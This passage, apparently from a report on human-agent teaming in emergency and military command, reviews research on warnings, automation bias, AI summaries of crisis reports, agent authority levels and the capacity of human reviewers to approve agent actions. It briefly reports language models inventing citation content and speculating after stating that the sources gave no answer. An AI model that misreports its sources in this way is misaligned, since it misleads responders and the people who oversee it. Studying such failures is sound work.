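Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students do a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, with a warning indicator to help them. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, developed the distinction between compliance and reliance.

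In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. For the Copenhagen model, the negative predictive value is 163,573/163,739, or 99.9 per cent. This does not justify complete reliance, because 99.3 per cent of the calls did not concern an arrest anyway. Silence lowers the probability of an arrest from 0.66 per cent to 0.10 per cent. About 15 per cent of arrests produce no alert, so a dispatcher who stops asking about breathing because the screen is blank will miss some of them.

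People do not separate compliance from reliance as neatly as the theory does. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students steered a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both groups with faulty alarms knew which kind of error to expect.

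Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge themselves and steered worse than those with the perfect alarm. When their alarm did sound, they responded about as fast as the perfect-alarm group (0.37 and 0.41 seconds). False alarms affected both reliance and the response to the alarm. Students in that group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, and they also steered worse while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure. Overall, the false-alarm group detected failures less well than students who had no alarm.

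Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower trust in the whole system. Their groups were small, and half of the trials contained a failure, whereas fewer than one Copenhagen call in a hundred concerned an arrest. Even so, 40 of the 72 alarms in the false-alarm condition (56 per cent) were true, three times the share in Copenhagen. The experiment supports counting lost attention among the harms of a false alert.

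### Cues that draw attention away

A correct cue can also do harm by drawing attention away from something more important. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues studied this in a virtual landscape projected around the participant, who had to find military targets. For half of the targets, an arrow showed where to look and turned into a frame around the target once it came into view. Sometimes an uncued nuclear device also appeared, which participants knew to expect and to report as a priority. Cues helped them find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the device. Showing the cues over the scene, rather than on a separate display, made the cued targets easier to find, but the overlaid images made small uncued targets harder to spot.

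*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a Flinders University thesis, reports a similar effect. In one experiment, people with cues missed unexpected objects more often than people without them, whether or not the cues were informative. Informative cues had the same effect in virtual reality, but people with uninformative cues behaved more like those with none. Adding clutter to a display may therefore have a less consistent effect than adding useful cues.

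This matters for ranked lists, although these experiments did not use them. A coordinator who works down a list of 60 highlighted messages may stop looking at the river gauges on the wall. Improving the ranking would not correct this, because a better list gives her less reason to check the gauges. One remedy is to make another person responsible for watching whatever the agent does not rank.

### Getting information to the right person

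Information that gets through every earlier step must still reach someone who can use it. Lewis, Sycara and colleagues, including Terri Lenox, examined this in the radar task, in which players identify contacts from readings spread across several menus.

In the first experiment, which used the single-operator version, the agent gave either a list of readings, a table showing which category each reading pointed to, or its own judgement of whether the contact was an aircraft, a ship or a submarine. The information sometimes contained errors, and the list and table let the operator check the agent more closely. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless found that operators did best with the agent's judgement. With it, they also did better at deciding whether the contact was civilian or military, which the agent did not help with, probably because they had more time and attention for that decision. The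 experiment supports showing less detail when the person has other work to do, but an operator who sees only the answer has little information to help them catch a mistake that the agent presents confidently.

In the second experiment, teams of three worked with no agent, the individual clipboard, the team clipboard (which also forwards readings), or the checklist. Teams with the team clipboard or the checklist identified more targets than those with the individual clipboard. The individual clipboard saved players from having to remember readings and kept them ready to share, but players still had to realise that a teammate needed a reading and pass it on.

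Lewis and colleagues point out that their teams were newly formed. Crews who have trained together may already know what to pass to whom, so they would probably gain less. The finding is useful for teams assembled during an emergency because an agent that forwards readings needs far less understanding of the job than one that makes the judgement.

An agent can also filter what it forwards by what the recipient already knows. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues simulated a military headquarters with an intelligence cell and an operations cell. The intelligence cell read incoming reports, looked up missing facts in a database and alerted the operations cell, which chose targets and assigned units. The intelligence cell followed explicit rules about when to send an alert. For example, it had to report a crowd if the operations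 cell did not know about it, if its size changed, or if a database check showed it was close enough to threaten a key building or supply route.

Fan and colleagues compared ten pairs of people with ten teams of one person and two agents, and the teams with agents performed significantly better. The agents advised on decisions as well as passing on information, so the result does not show how much the forwarding contributed. The study was also a simulation, with a short list of threats and rules written in advance. In the flood room, a rule based on water depth would still have sent the Mill Lane message to the wrong desk.

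### Language-model summaries of crisis reports

A summary leaves out most of what the agent has read, and fluent prose makes the gaps hard to see. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) measured these gaps in situation reports, which relief organisations use to share needs, actions and key figures. Kumar compared 121 professional reports from five disasters with 261 that two DeepSeek models had written from each day's Twitter posts. Other language models judged how fully each report covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, damage, funding and access.

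The machine reports scored well by that measure. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports scored 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three other judging models gave the professional reports higher scores.

For Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the machine reports contained between 5.4 and 11.0 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. For figures on deaths, injuries and missing people, the share ranged from 12.5 to 52.1 per cent. For every disaster, every judge also found that the machine reports gave their date, issuing organisation and report number less fully than the professional ones.

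Most of the official figures missing from the machine reports were also missing from the posts used as input. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the numbers in the machine reports matched a number in that day's posts, and Kumar confirmed 24 of 25 such matches by hand. Only 14 to 20 per cent of the official figures matched anything in the posts, and 21 of the 25 matches Kumar checked were coincidences. A check of 50 official figures marked as absent found five in the posts. A better model could not have recovered most of the official figures from that input. The posts were a small, labelled sample of English-language tweets, so the percentages do not apply to social media as a whole.

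The usual ways of scoring summaries would have missed the problem. BERTScore, a common measure of how closely a text resembles a reference text, tended to be lower for the more complete reports in all three disasters. An organisation that chose a tool because its output resembled past reports could end up with one that leaves more out. Kumar recommends testing a tool on past emergencies, comparing its figures with the official ones from the same day, and finding out which inputs it used.

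Better sources solve only part of the problem. Decostanzi and colleagues built their system to work from UN documents, aid organisations' publications and news. It splits each document into four-sentence passages and groups related ones. A language model then writes questions about each group, answers them from passages it retrieves, citing its sources, and combines the answers into summaries that keep the citations. The system wrote reports on 13 crises from 1,117 documents, for less than two dollars each on average.

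Reviewers checked 983 claims and 1,146 citations from 130 of its answers. The sources fully supported 76.4 per cent of the claims. The content of about 34 citations (3.0 per cent) was entirely made up. Some answers stated that the sources gave no clear answer and then speculated anyway. Five humanitarian experts compared the reports with those of two other systems, and none of the three did especially well on reliability. The models dated from early 2025, so current ones may make fewer such errors, but Kumar's models from August 2026 still could not report what was missing from their input.

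Vague wording also loses information. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) describes a method called TIGER that uses a map of the evidence to repair a draft one fact at a time. In a case study with reports on five disasters, it changed "numerous road closures" to "a 9-mile stretch of Interstate 95 in Dillon County", and "in some areas" to a named town. A dispatcher needs that kind of detail to route a crew around a closure, but a wrong place name may send the crew somewhere it is not needed.

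### Checking for hidden errors

People using a filter see its false alerts but rarely see its omissions, so somebody has to look for the omissions. The simplest way is to read a random sample of what the agent suppressed. If a reviewer checks *n* items and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. In the invented flood room, the coordinator opens nine of the 180 messages the agent hides each hour, or 108 in a twelve-hour shift. If she finds no mistakes, the agent could still be wrong about up to 2.8 per cent of the messages it hides, or about five an hour.

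Finding errors by random sampling takes a lot of staff time when they are rare. In Copenhagen, there was one missed arrest for every 986 calls without an alert. *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports that staff reviewing 9-1-1 calls at a US emergency centre needed 11.5 minutes per call on average. At that pace, finding a single missed arrest would take about 189 hours. A reviewer listening only for signs of an arrest would be faster, but would still spend most of the time on calls with no missed arrest. Matching calls to the national registry, as Blomberg and colleagues did, finds missed arrests without anyone listening to every call that had no alert.

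A flood room has no such registry, but after each rescue staff can search the hidden messages for earlier ones from the same address. They can also sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, where the agent's decisions are most likely to have been borderline. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest-scoring messages, because the agent may have given a very low score to a message it misread completely.

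Data age needs a separate check because an accurate figure can mislead if it is old. Suppose the coordinator reads at 14:50 that the river stands at 2.1 metres. The agent wrote the summary a minute ago, but the gauge took the reading at 14:05, and the river is rising by 30 centimetres an hour. The water could now be more than 20 centimetres higher. The screen should therefore show the time of the observation as well as the time the agent last updated the summary. If the agent merges several reports, it should keep the time of each, because one new message can otherwise make old ones look current. When a gauge or data feed stops, the screen should show that it has stopped rather than continue to display the last value.

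The reader also needs a way to trace information back to its source. In the system that Decostanzi and colleagues built, each citation opens the original paragraph and gives the document's title and a link. When several people and agents have changed a message, a provenance record can help the reader trace it back in the same way. Somebody still has to open the link, because many of the citations in the test of Decostanzi and colleagues' system did not fully support the claim. Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources rather than its headings.

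The coordinator cannot open every source during a flood. She can open only those behind facts that would change where a crew goes and behind summaries that mention homes but not the people in them. Opening the original Mill Lane message would take her about 20 seconds, and she would learn that somebody in the house cannot get upstairs.

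## Choosing whether the agent informs, recommends or acts

After the coordinator in the flood room opens the Mill Lane message, somebody has to choose a crew and send it. The agent could only show her where the crews are, or it could dispatch a boat and tell her afterwards. Most designs fit one of six arrangements, which condense the ten-level scale. The table lists them from least to most agent authority, with an example of each.

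| What the agent does | In the flood room | What speeds up | What the coordinator can still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organises information | Maps free crews and rescue requests | Finding and comparing facts | A poor choice of crew, but not a request missing from the map |
| Offers several options | Lists three crews | Searching for candidates | A bad option on the list; a better one left off only if she looks beyond it |
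| Recommends one | Proposes Boat 2 | Comparing the candidates | A bad choice, if she makes the comparison again herself |
| Acts after approval | Sends Boat 2 when she clicks "yes" | Choosing and giving the order | A bad order, if she examines it before clicking |
| Acts unless vetoed | Sends Boat 2 after 30 seconds unless she says no | The whole decision, even when she is busy | A bad order that she notices within 30 seconds |
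| Acts and reports | Sends Boat 2 and tells her | The whole decision, with no wait | A bad order, but only after the boat has left |

With each step down the table, the coordinator does less of the work that would show her a mistake. If she compares the crews on a map herself, she will probably see that Boat 2 has to use a road she closed ten minutes ago. If the agent proposes Boat 2, the closed road is still on the map, but she has no particular reason to look at it.

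Letting the agent act is suitable when the action is easy to undo. A human supervisor can recall a boat by radio a minute after it leaves, losing about two minutes, but can't take back an evacuation order that 3,000 residents have already received.

Authority can also vary between the stages of one job, as in the dispatch centre. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) cites THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its software does much of the work of gathering and analysing information and selecting a response, but a person controls whether the response goes ahead.

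### When the recommendation is wrong

Automation bias matters most when an agent is usually right, because people then have little practice in rejecting its advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) in which people identified and engaged aircraft in an air-defence task. Some participants received information about a target's status, and others received a recommendation about its identity. Imperfect advice did more harm when it came as a recommendation than when it came as information.

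Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a more realistic version. Participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, another showed the top three, and the third showed only the best. The decision aids gave correct advice 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

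When the advice was correct, the aids made decisions more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that showed a single choice helped most. People also decided significantly faster with correct decision aids. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. It fell further with the aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, presumably because its users had seen fewer errors and checked less.

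Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information gathering and analysis very highly, but should keep decision automation moderate unless it is almost perfectly reliable. The experiment supports a stricter limit, because even the full ranked list, the mildest of the decision aids, misled people. Offering several options therefore protects a team less than it seems to. A ranking already contains the agent's judgement of which option is best, whereas the information aid left participants to weigh the distances themselves.

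A recommendation can still be worth having on average. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by *g* percentage points, wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, and the agent is right a share *r* of the time. Then

average change in accuracy = *rg* − (1 − *r*)*l*

Suppose the agent raises people's accuracy by 10 points when it is right (*g*) and lowers it by 25 when it is wrong (*l*). An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time then raises accuracy by 8 − 5 = 3 points overall, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time lowers it by 10 − 6 = 4 points. Improving the agent from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore add seven points if *l* stayed the same. But people follow a better agent more readily, which raises *l*. If *l* rose to 45 points, the improved agent would still lower accuracy by one point. An aid can also raise average accuracy while making people worse in the cases it gets wrong,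 which helps to explain why operators in the radar experiments of Lewis and colleagues could do best overall with the agent's bare judgement.

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* found that people using an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time were less accurate and slower on trials in which it was wrong. The extra time suggests that some noticed a problem, although many still chose wrongly. The size of the effect varied between people, so a team can't assume that its reviewers are equally resistant to it.

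Time pressure makes the problem worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that people gave significantly more weight to an AI's estimate when they were hurried, and that wrong estimates did more damage. AI support also seemed to reduce the overall loss of accuracy caused by hurrying. Both effects are likely in a dispatch centre, where an agent is most helpful at the busiest hour, when dispatchers are also least likely to challenge its mistakes.

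One possible safeguard is to have the person decide before seeing the agent's answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an experiment that compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. In each of ten scenarios, participants identified an aircraft, then saw a right or wrong recommendation labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. This order lets researchers measure how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. A team could use the same order for its few gravest decisions, but it would lose most of the time the agent saves.

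### Routine gains and losses at failure

The agent can also stop working, leaving the person to take over. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while the automation works and hurts when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls further.

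The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more at one stage of a decision or extended to a later stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

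| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently the outcomes changed with automation, but they don't show how many more errors people made. The workload result was borderline, and two of the 12 experiments found strongly opposite results. Still, each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefits and some losses, which is evidence against a middle level that brings the benefits without the losses.

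The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The second figure apparently comes from only two of the six experiments, and the researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the main results. Still, their explanation is plausible that people who choose actions themselves keep up the understanding they need to take over. The six include the experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues, so those experiments and the meta-analysis are not fully independent evidence for the boundary.

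*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar benefit from leaving the final choice to a person. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target but they kept control of weapon release than under full automation.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather study those workplaces directly and draw principles from them. In 2019 they reported process-control data that did not show the expected effect of automation. Wickens and colleagues reply that the data were not a proper test of what happens when automation fails. Neither position offers much reassurance to the managers of a flood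 room. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the managers cannot predict the effect of a given level of authority from laboratory results and have to find out by making the agent fail in an exercise.

### Whether a person improves on the agent

Rovira and colleagues studied how an aid affects a person. An organisation also needs to know what the person adds to the agent, since human approval takes time and money. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

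| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not clearly above zero) |

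On average, AI therefore helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The result varied by task in one of the pooled studies, by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

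This evidence is mostly about recommendations, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which subtasks went to the person and which to the AI. Their four results averaged +0.22, but with so few results the true average could easily be zero. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that sharing a single decision often goes badly because people tend to combine the advice with their own judgement and usually give one or the other too much weight. It recommends teaming people with decision aids only where their abilities complement each other.

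Those AI systems were mostly older, single-purpose models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). Only 171 of the results could be compared with the AI alone, and in those the pair again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), even though the models were more capable.

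The larger collection does strengthen the case for dividing the work. Experiments in which people and AI handled different subtasks showed more benefit by both measures. These experiments may have differed in other ways, so the result is a reason to test dividing subtasks but doesn't prove that it works. The checks on the AI agents' work also covered only 30 papers at each step.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found only ten in which participants were told whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. When participants received both feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the human-AI pair tended to do better than the human or the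 AI alone, whichever was better (+0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero). With explanations but no feedback, the pair clearly did worse (−0.31). No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so the difference might have another cause.

If Berger and colleagues are right, approvers who never learn how the recommendations they approved turned out will not get much better at judging them. An ambulance service can give its approvers this feedback by matching calls to hospital records. A headquarters may wait weeks to learn what a strike hit, or never find out, and its approvers will learn little from feedback that late or unreliable.

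Another recent approach is to let the AI rule out some options and leave the final choice to the person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested this with a wildfire game in which players tried to save as many squares of forest as possible. Researchers trained an AI to play the game on its own, then used it to narrow the actions open to the players, which improved the players' decisions. The person still has to think about the remaining actions, which a single recommendation does not require. But the agent also gains some authority to act, because a player cannot choose an action that it has wrongly removed.

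### Machine-made plans in the DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test agents that generate options for officers who direct aircraft and other forces in battle. Software teams watched the officers at work, wrote tools in a week or two, and compared the results of officers who used the tools with those of officers who had none. The results come from the service's own accounts: Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, for the first experiment; the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* for the second; and Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, for the third.

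| Experiment | Task | Speed | Number of options | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (April 2025) | Work out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid ones | Error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2 (July 2025) | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people | Accuracy similar to people's; 70% valid in one case |
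| DASH 3 (September 2025) | Draw up courses of action (complete plans) | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Multiple plans; no count given | 97% for the best tool, against 48% for people |

The drop from 19 minutes to less than one is too large to dismiss, even if the exact figures are generous. The quality figures are harder to interpret, partly because they compare the best of several tools (97 per cent) with typical human performance (48 per cent). Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may have lowered the human score. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley does not give the number of plans or explain who judged them viable.

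The DASH 3 comparison also sets machine plans against human plans, and does not show how good the machine plans were once officers had selected and corrected them. One officer described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The quality of the corrected plans would be the most useful thing to measure, because people often worsen the work of a partner that performs better than they do. DASH 1 came closer to measuring this, because officers worked through one scenario without tools and then a similar one with them. However, the unaided scenario always came first, so the officers may have improved partly through practice.

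An agent can also generate more options than a person can review. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which is roughly 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. If 70 per cent were valid, as in the case the Air Force mentions, 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid. Nobody could read them all, so another program would have to choose which ones a commander sees, and the agent would then be recommending.

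TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic press release on DASH 2 with the more measured view of an official who said that a human still has to decide whether an action is right. The organisers of DASH 3 said they saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in that experiment.

*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again observed faster decisions in a related experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers another DASH event. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool with a similar purpose and persistent concerns about how the military will govern such agents.

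### Approval when recommendations multiply

How well human approval of every action protects people depends on how long the reviewer has for each one. Officials often promise such approval in response to worries about fast agents. In a hypothetical headquarters, three reviewers each work eight hours, a total of 86,400 seconds. The agent is wrong in 5 per cent of its recommendations. A reviewer who studies a wrong one for *t* seconds catches it with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/60), which is 39 per cent after half a minute, 63 per cent after one minute and 99 per cent after five.

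If the agent makes *N* recommendations and the reviewers divide their time equally, each gets 86,400/*N* seconds, and the number of errors that pass review is

0.05 × *N* × exp(−86,400 / 60*N*)

| Recommendations in 8 hours | Seconds for each | Errors made by the agent | Errors that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 288 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 600 | 144 | 30 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 50 | 12 |
| 3,000 | 29 | 150 | 93 |

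When the agent makes ten times as many recommendations, about 750 times as many errors get through, because the agent makes more errors and the reviewers catch a smaller share of them. The organisation chart would be the same in all four rows, with a person approving every action.

A more accurate agent would not offset the increase from 300 to 3,000 recommendations. If its error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent, about 19 errors would still get through at 3,000 recommendations, compared with 0.1 at 300 under the higher error rate. Bringing the figure back to 0.1 by adding staff would take about 45 reviewers, 15 times as many for ten times the work.

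The formula is an optimistic assumption. Under it, reviewers never tire, spend no time on anything else, and can find any error if they look long enough. Some errors look right however long a person studies them, for example when the agent's source is out of date and the reviewer sees only the agent's summary. If one error in five were like this, about three would pass even at 300 recommendations. Automation bias would make the results worse, particularly if hurried reviewers rely on the agent as the people in the pathology experiment did.

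Reviewers could instead keep spending 288 seconds on each recommendation and finish 300 of the 3,000. The other 2,700, including about 2,565 that were correct, would wait if the agent needed approval to act. If the agent could act unless vetoed, it would carry out all 2,700, including about 135 that were wrong.

To choose between the two rules, a team can compare harms as it would for an alert threshold. If a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, veto is the better rule when

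*p* × harm of a wrong action < (1 − *p*) × harm of leaving a right action undone

At an error rate of 5 per cent, veto is better as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times the harm of a missed right one. Sending a spare boat to the wrong street would probably meet that condition, but bombing the wrong building almost never would, because waiting usually does far less than one-nineteenth of the harm of killing the people inside. Since the harms differ from one action to another, a single rule for a whole agent is a poor idea. The flood room might let the agent move pumps and report afterwards, let it assign crews subject to veto, and require approval before it tells a district to evacuate.

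Teams can also give riskier recommendations more review time. Suppose the agent, or a separate program, could pick out the 300 riskiest of the 3,000 recommendations, and these contained 100 of the 150 errors. If the reviewers spent all their time on those 300, about one error would pass among them and 50 among the rest, for a total of 51 instead of 93. However, 2,700 actions would go ahead without review, and the organisation should record them as unreviewed, not approved. It should also check a sample of them, as the flood room does with hidden messages.

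### The lives that slow work costs

A defender of fast agents can reply that these calculations count the agent's errors but leave out the people who die while a human team works. The reply has some force. It would be unfair to compare an agent with a flawless human team, since human teams also make mistakes. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests, and the officers in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes to produce plans, fewer than half of which were viable. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of US Air Force special operations credits such a tool with protecting aircraft in the American campaign against Iran.

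The meta-analyses also show that where an AI alone outperforms a person alone, giving the person the final decision tends to make the result worse and slower to reach. Anyone who supports human approval therefore needs evidence that the approver catches errors.

But the harm from delay varies widely. A patient in cardiac arrest becomes less likely to survive with each minute, and the same may be true of an aircraft under missile attack. A planned strike on a building can often wait an hour without anybody dying as a result. The case for speed is strong when somebody is in immediate danger, but it does not apply to every function the same software can perform. A commander's remark that a tool saved aircraft is weak evidence of how many it saved, because nobody knows what the crews would have done without it.

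The average scores in the meta-analyses have a similar limit, because they weight all errors of the same kind equally. A human approver who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they stop one error that would have killed many people.

A plan that is prepared quickly also does not have to be approved quickly. On the DASH 3 figures, a headquarters could get a machine-made plan in one minute, let an officer examine it for five, and still finish 13 minutes sooner than a human team. On the invented review curve, the officer would catch 99 per cent of errors in those five minutes. If the headquarters instead generated a plan every minute and the same officer had to approve them all, she would have one minute for each and would catch 63 per cent.

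## Setting when control passes between person and agent

A headquarters might have an officer approve every machine-generated plan on a quiet day, but let the agent carry out minor plans without approval when a backlog builds. Someone then has to decide how large the backlog must be before control passes to the agent, who makes the switch, and how the officer takes back the decisions afterwards.

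### Fixed, adaptive and adjustable divisions

A fixed division of functions stays as the designers set it. In an adaptive division, the software changes who does what, for instance by taking over crew assignments when a queue passes some limit. In an adjustable division, a person makes the change by handing a function over and taking it back when she chooses.

A fixed division is the easiest to learn and train for. Everyone knows who has which function, and nobody spends time on handovers. However, it can suit only a narrow range of conditions. In the invented flood room, the coordinator working with her agent has time to spare on a normal night but none when the number of messages doubles. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) argue in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that fixed allocations may work less and less well as time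 pressure shifts workloads and priorities.

An adaptive division of tasks can help someone who is too busy to ask for help. Neerincx and colleagues cite a 2010 study by de Greef and colleagues, which found that this approach significantly improved efficiency in a real command-and-control setting. The drawback is that the division changes when the person is busiest, and she may not notice.

When a coordinator can adjust the division of work herself, she knows what she has handed over. She can also act on things the software has no record of, such as a relief crew that is about to arrive. But managing the division adds to her work, and she has little time for it when she is overloaded. For many time-critical teams, a sensible compromise is for people to set the switching rules during quiet hours and for the software to apply them during busy ones.

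### What sets off a transfer

Five kinds of trigger are common. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Trigger | In the flood room | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | With 30 messages unread, the agent starts assigning crews to minor calls | The length of a queue does not show how hard the messages are |
| Performance | After three of the coordinator's routes run into closed roads, the agent offers to plan the next one | The cause may be bad information, which the agent has too |
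| Event | The river passes three metres, so evacuation decisions go to the coordinator | Designers have to foresee the event |
| Elapsed time | The coordinator has not answered a question for four minutes, so the agent decides | She may be busy, absent or unaware of the question |
| A person's request | The coordinator hands over crew assignment before a briefing | An overloaded person may not realise she needs help |

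Software can also estimate workload from signs of stress, but Neerincx and colleagues warn that such monitoring may conflict with people's privacy.

The early system MokSAF used performance as a trigger for passing control between person and agent. Payne, Lenox and colleagues built it for three people acting as military commanders (*Agent-Based Support for Human/Agent Teams*). Each commander chose the units for a platoon and planned its route. The platoons had to meet on time, without running out of fuel, and with the right mix of units between them.

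Each commander could get help from one of three route-planning agents. The least independent agent checked a route the commander had drawn and reported its fuel use, travel time and any terrain the platoon could not cross. Another improved the commander's route, and the most independent found the best route by itself. An interface agent monitored progress. It advised a commander who kept drawing impossible routes to use a different planner, and suggested changing the units if several routes needed more fuel than was available.

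The planners were meant to free commanders to work on the mix of units. In experiments with groups of three, however, people concentrated on the routes and neglected the units, whichever planner they had. The radar operators studied by Lewis and colleagues did better at a second decision when an agent took over the first. People therefore sometimes shift their attention to where designers want it, but a plan for passing control should not rely on this.

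*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* proposes a broader performance trigger. Team members score how far they trust each other, and functions move between them as the scores change. Trust has three parts: capability (whether a member is able and free to perform the function now), predictability (how likely the member is to succeed) and integrity (whether the member keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits). If the most suitable member has a low score, the function can go to the next most suitable, provided that member would also stay within the legal and ethical limits. This allocation resembles a contract between whoever performs a function and whoever it affects.

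The only demonstration is a simulation of four software agents exploring a maze without people, and the researchers based the agents' ability scores on their own assumptions. A combined score could also hide a serious weakness. If capability, predictability and integrity were each scored out of three and the scores were added, an agent with zero for integrity and three for each of the others would tie with one that had two for each.

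### The office assistant that cancelled meetings

Elapsed time, seemingly the simplest trigger for passing control, caused trouble in the Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used every day. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the problem and the repair. Each user had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday could, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

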